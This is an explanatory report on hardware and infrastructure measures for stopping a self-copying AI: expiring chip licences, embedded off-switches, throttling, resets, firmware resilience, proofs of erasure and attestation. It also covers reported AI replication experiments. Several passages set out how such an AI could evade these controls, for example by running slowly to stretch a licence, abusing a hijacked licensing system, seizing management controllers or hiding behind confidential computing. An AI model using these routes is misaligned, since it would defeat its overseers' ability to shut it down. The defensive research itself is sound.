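Petrie's example licence grants 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks how long a chip is in use. The firmware would not have to detect what the chip was doing, so Petrie expected the changes to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. A proof of concept might take three months, and chips already sold could have the system within a year. Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features, including a check that blocks altered or outdated firmware.

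This version has two weaknesses against replication. The chip must permanently record which licences it has used, and it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of suitable memory. If each licence used up one bit and a chip had 100 bits to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. Owners could also stockpile unused licences, and an AI that took over a server would get any stored there. Petrie proposes to prevent stockpiling by issuing new licences only after the chip has proved that it used the old ones. The chip could avoid the memory limit by instead requesting approval with a fresh random number each time.

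### The embedded off-switch, step by step

Petrie's September 2025 design builds on the random-number approach. It spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data, and operates independently as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
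2. The block generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that it will almost certainly never produce again.
3. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the chip's owner sends them to an authoriser.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with a private key. The result is a licence that works only for that nonce.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has hardwired into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
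6. Each operation that the block performs reduces the allowance by one.
7. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work until a new licence arrives.

An old licence is useless because it doesn't match the current nonce. Each block would need about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of its area.

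| Design | Where the check happens | What runs out | Which chips could have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS operating licence | A security module on the chip | A periodically renewed key | New data-centre chips, after 18 months to four years of development |
| Firmware licensing | Signed firmware | A number of clock cycles | New chips and some already sold, within about a year |
| Embedded off-switch | Thousands of circuits across the chip | A number of operations, counted in each circuit | Future generations |

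An attacker who finds one flaw in a firmware lock may be able to unlock the whole chip. With embedded blocks, an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic they control. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* addresses attacks by a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips or, in the most ambitious case, by a nation state with physical access. The blocks must also not let anyone spy on lawful users or shut them out.

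A self-copying AI needs only a few chips, so a lock that protects 10,000 chips but fails on two would not stop it. But much of the design's complexity is there to resist physical attacks, which an AI could not carry out alone. It would be more likely to steal the signing key, find a logical flaw in the blocks or get its requests approved under false pretences.

The last of these looks possible in the main version of the design. The blocks store no secrets that could be stolen, but as a result the authoriser can't tell from a random nonce which chip produced it. An AI that had broken into an approved customer's licensing system could therefore submit nonces from chips elsewhere. The authoriser could limit each customer to the number of licences its known chips need. Some of the paper's alternative blocks would prevent this by tying each licence to a block's own identity or secret key.

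All of this is still only a design on paper. Even if a chipmaker adopted it, designing and manufacturing the new chips would take years, and replacing older accelerators would take longer.

### How long should a licence last?

Short licences stop a copied model sooner but need more renewals. If the authoriser refuses to renew any chip's licence, an AI can keep spreading until the licences already granted run out:

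further hops ≤ remaining licence time ÷ time per hop

The table assumes that each hop takes 50 minutes, close to the pace of Palisade's chain of copies, and that the chips renewed their permission just before the refusal. The signature rates are for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each.

| Licence lasts, at full load | Successive hops before it runs out | Signatures needed per second |
|---|---|---|
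| 1 week | 201 | 1,700 |
| 1 day | 28 | 12,000 |
| 12 hours | 14 | 23,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 280,000 |
| 10 minutes | 0 | 1.7 million |

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses two licences per block per day in its example. Moving to one an hour would multiply the number of signatures by twelve, and using 10,000 blocks per chip would multiply it by a further ten. A few ordinary servers could calculate 280,000 signatures a second, but the design keeps the private keys in secure devices and may require several parties to take part in each approval, which would make that rate much harder to reach.

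Outages are probably a bigger obstacle, as they would be for guard processors whose rules expired quickly. The paper recommends licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore a broken connection or carry the nonces and licences on storage devices. The connection also creates a small security risk, because each renewal sends about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data out of the chip. A site with 10,000 chips and hourly licences would send 100 megabytes an hour, about a fifth of what a cap of one megabit per second allows. An intruder could hide stolen data in that traffic, but would have to intercept the data before it reached the authoriser, and chips whose nonces never arrived would halt.

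Shortening the licence period also helps little when people are slow to respond. The total delay is the time needed to notice the copy and decide to act, plus the time left on the licence. If noticing an intrusion takes ten days, cutting the licence from 12 hours to one shortens the total delay by less than 5%. Hourly licences would be worthwhile only if people could detect and confirm replication within a few hours.

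Operators who can still reach a machine could cut its power before its licence runs out. This would reset the chip's allowance to zero, and the authoriser could then refuse a new licence. In the firmware version, however, the chip might find another unused licence in storage when it restarted.

### The allowance counts operations, not hours

The licence periods in the table apply to a chip running at full load. An embedded block reduces its allowance only when it performs an operation, so an allowance that lasts an hour at full load would last 20 hours at 5% load. An AI that knew about the switch could work slowly to keep running longer. It would also spread more slowly, but it could remain hidden long after the authoriser stopped renewing licences.

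Clock cycles follow time more closely because they continue even when a running chip has little to do, although a chip can lower its clock speed. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities that a licence could limit, including energy, memory traffic and elapsed time. Limiting elapsed time would solve the problem most directly, but the chip would need a clock that the AI could not slow down, reset or cut off from power. Engineers could combine an expiry time with a limit on operations, so that the chip would stop at whichever came first.

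### The switch does not detect anything

Petrie's embedded design doesn't specify how the authoriser decides whom to approve. That makes sense for smuggled chips, because their holders would have to lie when applying for licences.

A self-copying AI might instead break into a lawfully owned server. The server's licensing software would keep requesting licences as usual, and the authoriser would have no reason to refuse them. The chip would run the copied model as long as the owner didn't notice it. Somebody would have to detect the copy by other means and identify the chip before the authoriser could withhold its licence. Otherwise the authoriser would have to stop a much larger group of chips.

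A dead-man's switch is most useful against hidden machines with no lawful user. It would be less useful against an AI that rents a server, because the cloud provider would keep the chip licensed for its paying customers.

Withholding a licence also stops every lawful job on the same chip. Stopping one accelerator will usually interrupt a model that runs across several. Nvidia raised the wider risk in its August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the uses of its GPUs. CNAS wanted licences mainly for data-centre chips, which would spare most such equipment, but a data centre can also run services that people urgently need.

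### Slowing the chip instead

A milder response is to slow the chip down, or throttle it. A false alarm would disrupt a lawful service without ending it, so operators could act on weaker evidence. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip without a valid licence could lose only some of its abilities, such as fast memory transfers. RAND proposes a stronger version, in which an unlicensed GPU would drop to 1% of its performance.

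The effect on a copied model depends heavily on which resource the chip limits. An Nvidia A100 running a 27-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter has to read all 54 gigabytes of weights from memory to write each token, which limits a single agent to about 37 tokens a second. Each token also takes about 54 billion arithmetic operations. With only 1% of its arithmetic capacity, the chip could still do enough operations for about 58 tokens a second, so the agent would write almost as fast as before, but reading a 10,000-token prompt would take nearly three minutes instead of about two seconds. If the chip instead kept only 1% of its memory speed, the agent would need almost three seconds to write each token.

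This is a good reason to throttle memory, as Malek (2026) proposes in *The AI Kill Switch*, another Princeton thesis. Malek used a GPU simulator to find out which cuts to the memory system reduced performance most effectively, and settled on shared memory, a small, fast store inside the GPU that its processing units use together. Shared memory is divided into banks that work in parallel, so switching some off reduces how much data the units can read at once. Malek then designed and tested circuitry that can do this while the chip is running. Like the limits that Ma and Forzani simulated, this circuitry slows the chip but doesn't determine when to slow it.

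Throttling may not be enough to contain an AI that replicates quickly. If a chip ran at a fifth of its normal speed, a hop that usually takes 54 minutes would take at most four and a half hours, and less if the AI spent much of that time waiting for files to transfer. People would have more time to respond, but the AI could still make several hops a day. It could also move to an unthrottled chip.

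### Permission for each job

Another way to avoid stopping lawful work is to license individual jobs instead of the whole chip. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes such a system, built on a small reconfigurable chip of the kind used in embedded devices. The design assumes that the device's ordinary software may be faulty or hostile, which would cover the case of an AI that had taken over the operating system.

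In this system, a separate board approves each job by encrypting the complete list of commands that start it, together with a sequence number. A gate between the processor and the accelerator holds the job until it has checked the whole list. The gate then marks the approval as used and itself sends the commands to the accelerator. If anything in the job has changed, or if the approval is not newer than the last one used, none of the commands get through. In tests with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of 14,700 altered or repeated ones.

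The gate added about ten microseconds to each job. One pass of the model took 210 jobs, so the gate added roughly two milliseconds per pass. The number of approvals would be a bigger problem at scale. A model that made 100 passes a second would need 21,000 approvals a second. Thirteen accelerators at that rate would need about as many approvals as a million chips with hourly embedded licences. Data-centre accelerators divide their work differently, so the real number could be much lower.

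El-Hadedy's gate also doesn't protect the data in memory. An approval specifies where the accelerator should find the weights, but an intruder could replace the weights stored there with another model's weights of the same shape. To stop a copied model, the system would need to check the weights separately. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that future licences could allow a chip to run only specific weights or approved jobs, but leaves the details to later research.

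### Would chipmakers build it?

The commercial precedent for chip licensing is not very encouraging. Both RAND and O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, which let customers pay to unlock features already in their processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and appears to have abandoned the programme. Critics had objected to paying again for hardware they had already bought. The product shows that a company can lock parts of a chip with licences, but it didn't have to withstand an attacker like the one Petrie describes. Its failure also suggests that customers may resist even limited locks.

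Companies disagree about whether to build kill switches into chips. Nvidia says its GPUs do not and should not have them. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, has called for them in the hardware of future AI systems, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*.

The Chip Security Act, a proposed US law, is unlikely to either require or forbid chips that stop when permission lapses. It would require companies to verify that advanced chips remain in authorised locations. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an explainer from an advocacy group that supports the act, claims that it explicitly forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes only rules out reading the act as a requirement to build them.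 Under that wording, chipmakers could still choose to add an expiring licence.

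## What does a hard reset remove, and what survives it?

A hard reset ends every program on a machine, including a copied model, but it clears only memory that needs power to keep its contents. Files on disk, firmware and stolen passwords survive it. A copy on another machine can also break in again through the same security flaw. Whether a reset works therefore depends on what software starts afterwards and what the neighbouring machines are running.

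### Five ways to stop a machine

| Action | What it clears | What can remain on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the program | The copy's working memory, including weights loaded on the accelerator | Weight files, programs that restart the copy, altered firmware |
| Restart the operating system | All running programs | The same files and firmware, and start-up instructions that launch the copy again |
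| Reset the accelerator | All work on the accelerator, which then needs its weights loaded again | Everything on the host, which can reload them |
| Cut the server's power | All working memory on the host and the accelerators | Disks and firmware |
| Reinstall from a trusted image | The contents of the system disk | Other disks, shared storage, firmware |

None of these actions affects copies elsewhere or cancels stolen credentials, such as the keys that other OpenAI agents reused after the Hugging Face breach. Operators therefore have to replace keys and passwords as well as the software.

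Clearing an accelerator's memory is easy. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia GPUs, describes how the driver overwrites the memory when a program releases it. In the GPU's confidential mode, a security processor overwrites it in response to signed commands, so that an untrusted host can't interfere. But the weight files are still on disk, and a drive that reads four gigabytes a second could reload the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B in about 30 seconds.

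Reinstalling helps only if the AI could not alter the installation image. Even an unaltered image will restore the AI if it is an approved model that has started copying itself and the image includes that model.

### The management controller can force a reset

Software can't block a reset made through the processor's reset pin or by cutting its power. In most servers, an operator can do either remotely through the management controller, which can also start the server from an installation image supplied over the network. The controller has its own processor, memory and storage, and keeps working while the server is off.

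An AI that has taken over the host may be able to take over the controller too. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) describes servers on which privileged host software can command the controller without logging in. With OpenBMC, a widely used open-source controller firmware, those commands include creating accounts and changing passwords. An AI could use them to give itself lasting access, and perhaps to lock the operator out.

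Attackers can also target controllers over the network. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (July 2026) reported that 36,872 of them were reachable from the public internet, some at companies that rent out GPUs. About two thirds revealed scrambled passwords before login, and roughly a third of those passwords were easy to recover. Controllers on internal networks are often no better protected. According to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, about 12% of them were open to anyone who could reach them, and the flaws Moore disclosed raised this to about one in three.

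An intruder can also move from the controller to the host. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, Nvidia's security team reports finding 18 flaws in widely used controller firmware. From the controller, the team gained access to the host's operating system without a host password. The firmware's maker, AMI, has since patched the flaws.

Malicious firmware in the controller can survive a reinstallation, and even new disks, because the controller has separate storage. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware found in 2021 that faked firmware updates and stayed in place. In 2019, the security company Eclypsium showed that altered controller firmware could remain on a rented cloud server after the customer left, and affect the next customer. Controllers are supposed to reject unauthorised firmware, but *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) recounts how researchers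 bypassed Supermicro's check and then its fix.

A controller's storage is far too small to hold a large model's weights, but a small program hidden there could download them again after every reset. Cutting the power at the rack would stop that program too, but only until the power returned. Nvidia advises keeping controllers on an isolated network and off the internet. This would block the easiest way to reach a controller from outside, but not access through the host.

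### A timer that only a remote party can postpone

An ordinary watchdog timer restarts a machine when its software freezes and stops postponing the restart. An intruder who controls the software can keep postponing it too. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019) proposed an authenticated watchdog timer, which accepts a postponement only if a remote server has signed it. The aim is to give the server "dominance" over a device, meaning that it can force the device to run software of its choice within a bounded time.

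Their system, CIDER, works roughly as follows:

1. After a reset, a small trusted program starts first. It checks the device's main software with the remote server, which approves it or sends a replacement.
2. The trusted program locks its own storage with a latch that only another reset can open, and starts the timer.
3. The main software takes over. To keep running, it gets a nonce from the timer and sends it to the server, along with signed evidence of which software the device started.
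4. If the server is satisfied, it signs a ticket containing the nonce and a number of extra seconds. The timer checks the ticket and extends the countdown.
5. If no valid ticket arrives in time, the timer resets the device, and the trusted program starts again.

This resembles a chip licence, except that the machine ends up running repaired software instead of standing idle. Xu and colleagues designed CIDER for devices such as traffic lights and lift controllers. They assumed that attackers would come over the network, as a self-copying AI would, and would not have physical access to the device.

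The prototypes ran on three small computers, with the timer on a separate chip costing less than $3. Even when the devices fetched a ticket every minute, benchmark programs ran only 0.28% to 0.64% slower on average. A normal start took 0.3 to 4.3 seconds longer than before. A start that also installed a tiny update took 16 to 30 seconds in total, but an AI server would need much longer because it has far more software to install.

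Like a chip licence, CIDER does not detect an intruder by itself. The evidence in step 3 describes the software the device started with, so the server may keep signing tickets after someone breaks into that software while it is running. A device can also obtain approval for its next start in advance, which would let compromised software survive one more reset. If nobody has repaired the flaw the attacker used, the attacker can break in again after a reset.

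Recovery is not guaranteed either. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) showed that attackers could make devices unavailable by manipulating the tickets, and that a flaw in the trusted firmware could let them block recovery. The paper's redesign falls back to a minimal mode during a network attack, which raised availability from 1.66% to 99.95%, counting the minimal mode as available.

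Nobody appears to have built an authenticated watchdog into an AI server. Adding the timer would be easier than resetting the whole server. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes a timer that needs no extra chip because it uses a protected area of the main processor. But Xu and colleagues require that any attached device able to reset the processor or write to its memory restart when the processor does. In an AI server, that could include the accelerators, network cards and drives, many of which have their own processors and firmware.

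### Starting from trusted software

A reset is useful only if the machine then starts clean software. With secure boot, each piece of start-up software checks the signature on the next piece and refuses to run it if the signature is wrong. This blocks an altered operating system but leaves the machine unable to start. CIDER's first step, which Xu and colleagues call gated boot, also fetches an approved replacement.

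Secure boot normally checks programs but not data such as a model's weights, so a signed operating system could start a signed inference program that loads an intruder's weights. To prevent this, the start-up process would also have to check the weights against an approved list, or the operator would have to erase every disk and reload the weights from a protected store.

Firmware needs its own checks. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes ways to protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect changes that still occur, and recover quickly. According to AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, the guidelines cover management controllers, storage devices, network controllers and GPUs as well as the main start-up firmware. An AI server needs this broad coverage because one infected component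 could reinfect the others after they are cleaned.

Some of the parts for a modern version already exist. AMI supplies start-up and controller firmware for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* applies the NIST guidelines to an open design for a server's root of trust, the small piece of hardware that the server's other security checks depend on. Petrie and colleagues suggest building a guarantee processor from open security-chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, or from a processor already inside Nvidia's GPUs. The same hardware might be able to run an authenticated watchdog.

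### Proving that memory was overwritten

An operator who trusts the hardware can clear working memory by switching the server off. An outside inspector may want evidence that the memory has been cleared. In a proof of secure erasure, the inspector has the machine fill its memory with specific random-looking data, then asks for random pieces of it. If the machine can return whichever pieces the inspector requests, it must be storing all the data, which leaves no room for a model.

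If the inspector sent all the data, filling the roughly 500 terabytes of memory and storage in a rack would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit connection, according to Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*. Sending a short seed and having the machine generate the data from it is quicker, but the machine could then cheat by storing only the seed and recalculating each piece on request.

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, prevent this with a time limit. Each piece of data is a hash that depends on earlier hashes, so recalculating a missing piece takes many steps. The proof is secure if:

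hashes a cheater can calculate before the deadline < hashes needed to recreate a missing piece

Amodo Design, an engineering company, tested this method on a server with H200 accelerators. The server's host processor could calculate 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 within an assumed deadline of one millisecond. The company therefore used pieces that took at least 65,536 hashes to recreate.

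Most of the computation goes into temporary hashes that the machine later discards. In one calculation, filling 130 gibibytes as a single structure would take 61 hours and require more than 2,000 hashes for each one kept. Splitting the memory into smaller structures cuts the time sharply. Amodo Design estimates that filling all the working memory in one compute tray of a GB200 rack, including the accelerators' memory, would take 43 minutes.

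Disks are the bottleneck. The company's test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged only about 160 while filling up. At that pace, a tray with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than 24 hours to fill. Possible remedies include writing to several drives at once and moving the drives out of the trays.

A proof that an AI server has been erased has to cover nearly all its memory. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua tested seven erasure methods on small devices in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025). They set the methods of Bursuc and colleagues to guarantee erasure of 90% of the memory, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheating device would pass. That may be enough to remove malware from a sensor, but a tenth of a large server's memory could still hold a model. Reaching 99% would take hundreds of timed questions, which is slow over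 the Bluetooth link they used. Over a link with one-millisecond round trips, the questions themselves would take less than a second.

Amodo Design expects to leave less than one gibibyte of memory unwiped, for the operating system and drivers. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the strongest compression mentioned earlier, that space could hold a model with about seven billion parameters if it held nothing else. The one-gibibyte estimate excludes other equipment with memory, such as network switches.

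An inspector could instead keep spare accelerator memory full, so that no hidden model fits beside the approved one. Monfared and colleagues tested a way to check that the memory stays full. They put random data in a GPU's memory and, at unpredictable moments, requested a calculation that needs all of that data. The answer comes late if someone has moved the data elsewhere to make room. This avoids restarting the server, but the approved job can't use the memory set aside for the test.

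### Resetting ten machines

Suppose ten servers are running copies of a model that got in through a flaw that nobody has patched. Resetting and reinstalling a server takes 30 minutes. A copy takes 54 minutes to install itself on a clean server, as in Palisade's chain, and every attempt succeeds. The table shows how many servers are running a copy.

| Time since the first reset began | Reset one at a time | Nine reset together, one missed | All ten reset together |
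|---|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 1:24 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2:18 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 3:12 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| 4:06 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| 5:54 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Resetting the servers one at a time achieves almost nothing, because each clean server returns to a network full of copies. By the time the operator reaches the tenth, most of the others are infected again. Missing a single server is nearly as bad, since the copy left on it can reinfect the rest. Most of Palisade's replication attempts failed, so real reinfection would probably be slower, but it would still happen if the copies had enough time.

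Resetting servers one at a time can work if it is fast enough. If each reset took six minutes, the last infected server would go down before a new copy reached the first clean one. Otherwise, the operator can keep clean servers disconnected until all ten are ready, or repair the flaw and replace stolen credentials before reconnecting each one. Even the result in the last column holds only if no copy outside the cluster can get in and nothing infectious survives in firmware or shared storage.

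Proofs of erasure have the same weakness. Amodo Design points out that the operator can move hidden data to another disk or server if an inspector checks them one at a time. The inspector therefore has to test all of them together.

### Resetting on a schedule

Operators could reset every server regularly without waiting for an alarm. This avoids the problem of false positives, because nobody has to decide which machines are infected. If the resets happen at different times, a new copy survives for half the reset interval on average. While clean targets are plentiful, the number of successors it leaves is roughly:

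successors per copy ≈ success rate × time between resets ÷ (2 × time per attempt)

The copies die out if the average number of successors per copy stays below one. If each attempt takes 54 minutes and 6% succeed, the rate on the third hop in Palisade's larger set of tests, daily resets would limit each copy to an average of 0.8 successors. At the 81% success rate that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved, the average would be about 11, and the operator would have to reset each server about every two hours to keep it below one.

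A ten-minute reset would use 0.7% of a server's time if done daily and 8% if done every two hours. Adding a 43-minute proof of erasure to each reset would raise those shares to about 4% and 44%. Erasing the disks as well would leave a server that is reset daily with no time for work, unless the operator made that step much faster.

Training jobs need coordinated resets, because stopping one server usually interrupts the whole job. If a job used 1,000 servers and each restarted once a day at a different time, the job would be interrupted every 86 seconds. If all the servers reset together at a planned time, the operator can first save a checkpoint, a snapshot of the training so far, and lose only the time needed to save and reload it. An unplanned reset also loses the work done since the last checkpoint, which averages half an hour with hourly checkpoints. Developers already cope with frequent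 restarts, as Meta did when training Llama 3.

An infection can also survive the reset in a checkpoint. Some common checkpoint formats can contain program code as well as weights, so the trusted software should accept only plain data and check that nobody has altered it.

Servers that run finished models lose less work in a reset, because they can complete their current requests and then reload the same weights. Operators usually restart a few of these servers at a time to keep the service available, so copies can survive on the ones still running. They could instead divide the servers into two groups that can't connect to each other, and reset one whole group while the other handles requests. This would need spare capacity, and a copy could still spread through any system with access to both groups, such as the cluster-management software.

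## What can a chip prove about itself to an outsider?

A chip can use a signed report, called an attestation, to prove to a regulator or customer anywhere that it is a genuine product of its maker and that it started up with particular software. The report doesn't show what a person or an AI does with that software, and it covers only the machine that sends it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that attackers can forge these reports on widely used server processors.

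### How attestation works

Attestation starts from the chip's root of trust, which in Nvidia's data-centre accelerators includes a secret key that Nvidia burns into each chip during manufacture. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, every chip has a different key, nobody can change it, and apparently only one security processor inside the chip can read it. Nvidia also signs a certificate for each chip, so outsiders can confirm that the key belongs to a real Nvidia product.

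The accelerator starts with secure boot, which allows only firmware signed by Nvidia to run. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset. The chip also measures the firmware by calculating a hash of each piece. It combines its fixed secret with these measurements to create a second key, which it uses to sign reports.

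These reports cover the accelerator's own firmware and settings. The operating system and the program that serves the model run on the host processor, so the host needs an attestation too. Recent Intel and AMD processors can create a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the cloud provider's software can't read it. Nvidia's confidential mode extends this protection to the accelerator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a verifier checks the two reports together and the accelerator releases the protected session's keys only after the checks succeed.

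### A regulator checks a server

Suppose a regulator has approved one model for a server with eight accelerators and wants to know whether the server is set up correctly. The exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The regulator lists the approved hashes for the virtual machine's start-up software. This software includes a serving program that refuses any weights except the approved model's. Nvidia supplies the approved values for the accelerators.
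2. The regulator sends the server a fresh nonce.
3. The host processor and each accelerator return a signed report containing the nonce. An accelerator's report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a setting.
4. The regulator checks the certificates, from each chip's own up to its maker's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised server could supply a false one. It also asks the maker whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
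5. The regulator checks the signatures and the nonce, which rules out a report saved earlier.
6. The regulator compares the hashes with the approved values. A single mismatch means that the server is not in the expected state.

The serving program in step 1 connects the report to a particular model, because the accelerator's measurements don't include the weights. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes a broader way to attest the properties of large generative models, using the same kinds of protected processors and accelerators. *C8s* (2026), a design for managing confidential software across a cluster, combines the evidence from a server's host and accelerators into one report, which could help a regulator with thousands of servers to check.

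### What a valid report establishes

If every check passes, the regulator knows that a genuine chip with a known identity started with the approved software and answered after receiving the nonce. This assumes that nobody has stolen the chip's keys or found a way around its protections.

Like CIDER's evidence, the measurements date from start-up, so a later break-in would not change them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, notes that attestation shows which code a machine loaded but not whether the code is correct.

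Attestation also does not show what an agent intends to do. In Palisade's experiments, Claude's own server would have passed attestation while Claude installed Qwen elsewhere, just as it would have passed a guarantee processor's checks. If an approved model copied itself to a second approved server, both servers would pass. The regulator could notice the extra copy by counting, for example if it had authorised ten deployments and received reports from eleven. But a copy on a machine that never reports would not be counted.

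A report can also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research from July 2026, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, on connections that rely on attestation. A client could verify a genuine server but send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. An infected server could similarly forward a regulator's nonce to a clean server and pass back the clean server's report. A regulator could detect the substitution by keeping a list of chip identities and requiring a separate report from each, because the clean server can't sign with the infected server's key. The list would not protect secret data, such as a key for decrypting weights, sent over the diverted connection.

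A genuine chip can fail attestation. Nvidia warned customers that some accelerators were failing because their memory had undergone a repair that certain driver versions didn't handle correctly. A newer driver fixed the problem. If a failed attestation had automatically stopped the chip, those customers would have lost the use of working accelerators.

### What current accelerators support

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other accelerators. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

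Nvidia's own documentation now describes support for several accelerators, the lack of which Ansari calls the central limitation of the technology. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a Hopper mode in which one confidential virtual machine uses eight accelerators with unencrypted links between them, and a Blackwell mode that encrypts the links and allows up to eight. Eight accelerators are more than enough for the Qwen models that Palisade's agents installed, though far too few for the frontier training that Ansari had in mind. Current products could therefore attest the kind of server that a self-copying AI would use, if the server's owner turned the feature on.

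### Hiding the work from the people who would monitor it

Confidential computing protects customers from their cloud provider, which makes it harder for the provider to detect a copied model. In Nvidia's full confidential mode, the accelerator's performance counters are off, and the management controller can read only basic information about the card's health. The provider can still measure power draw and the volume of network traffic from outside, but these are weak evidence of a copy. An AI that rented a confidential virtual machine would get the same privacy as any other customer.

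Confidential computing interferes with detection much more than with shutdown, because the provider can still stop the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge that no software can prevent a hostile provider from disconnecting the network or cutting the accelerator's power. They treat this as an attack on the customer, but an operator would need to do the same thing to a rogue copy. A reset also destroys the keys that protected the session.

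Confidential computing can make replication harder. If a developer runs its model in a confidential virtual machine, an intruder who has taken over the host can't read the weights. If the weights are encrypted in storage, the developer can also use attestation to decide which machines receive the key. Neither measure would stop an agent that already has access to the decrypted weights inside the virtual machine.

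A provider could regain some oversight by running a monitor inside the protected area. It would accept a confidential job only if the start-up software included an approved monitor, which attestation would confirm. The monitor could check which weights the job had loaded, what commands an agent was running and where the agent was sending data, but it would report only whether the job had broken a rule. A yes-or-no verdict every ten minutes would reveal at most 144 bits a day about the customer's work.

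O'Gara and colleagues suggest something similar for regulators, who could receive verifiable reports on training and deployment, or have a model evaluated without getting its weights. Ansari thinks more research is needed before workloads on accelerators can be attested to the standard a regulator would need. The monitor would have much better evidence of replication than a power meter provides, but someone would still have to write rules that distinguish a forbidden copy from an ordinary deployment. The monitor would also need protection, because an agent that took control of the virtual machine's operating system could otherwise switch the monitor off or feed it false information without changing the start-up measurements.

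### How attackers defeated the protections

Several attacks since 2025 have broken the guarantees that attestation depends on.

| Attack | Guarantee that failed | Access needed | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Protection of memory on some Intel servers, including the keys that sign reports | Physical access to the server | Intel: outside the scope of its protection |
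| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Secrecy of protected memory on newer Intel and AMD servers; genuineness of reports | Physical access and control of the operating system's core | Intel and AMD: out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Assurance that memory returns the latest data; genuineness of reports on Intel servers | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
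| Fabricked (2026) | Separation of protected memory from the host on AMD servers; genuineness of reports | Control of the host's software only | AMD issued firmware updates |

The TEE.fail attack did the most damage to attestation. The researchers produced an Intel attestation report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at the highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The engineer puts the cost of the attack at about $1,000 and the time at 15 minutes. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also has to compromise the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system.

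SecurityWeek reports that the attack also broke attestation on Nvidia's accelerators, because their confidential mode relies on the host processor's confidential virtual machine. The researchers could run work on an accelerator outside the protected area and still pass Nvidia's check. Requiring reports from two makers' chips therefore adds less security than it seems to.

Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope, the same reply it had given to WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it had no plans to provide mitigations, and it took the same position on another physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Customers could easily have expected more, since Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against basic physical attacks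 on memory connections among Nvidia's goals. A maker can still choose to act on an out-of-scope attack. For example, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a flaw that also required physical access.

A year later, the DDRop attack showed that the problem remained. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the researchers took full control of protected virtual machines on Intel servers but had a more limited effect on AMD's. The weakness is in the hardware, so a simple software patch can't fix it.

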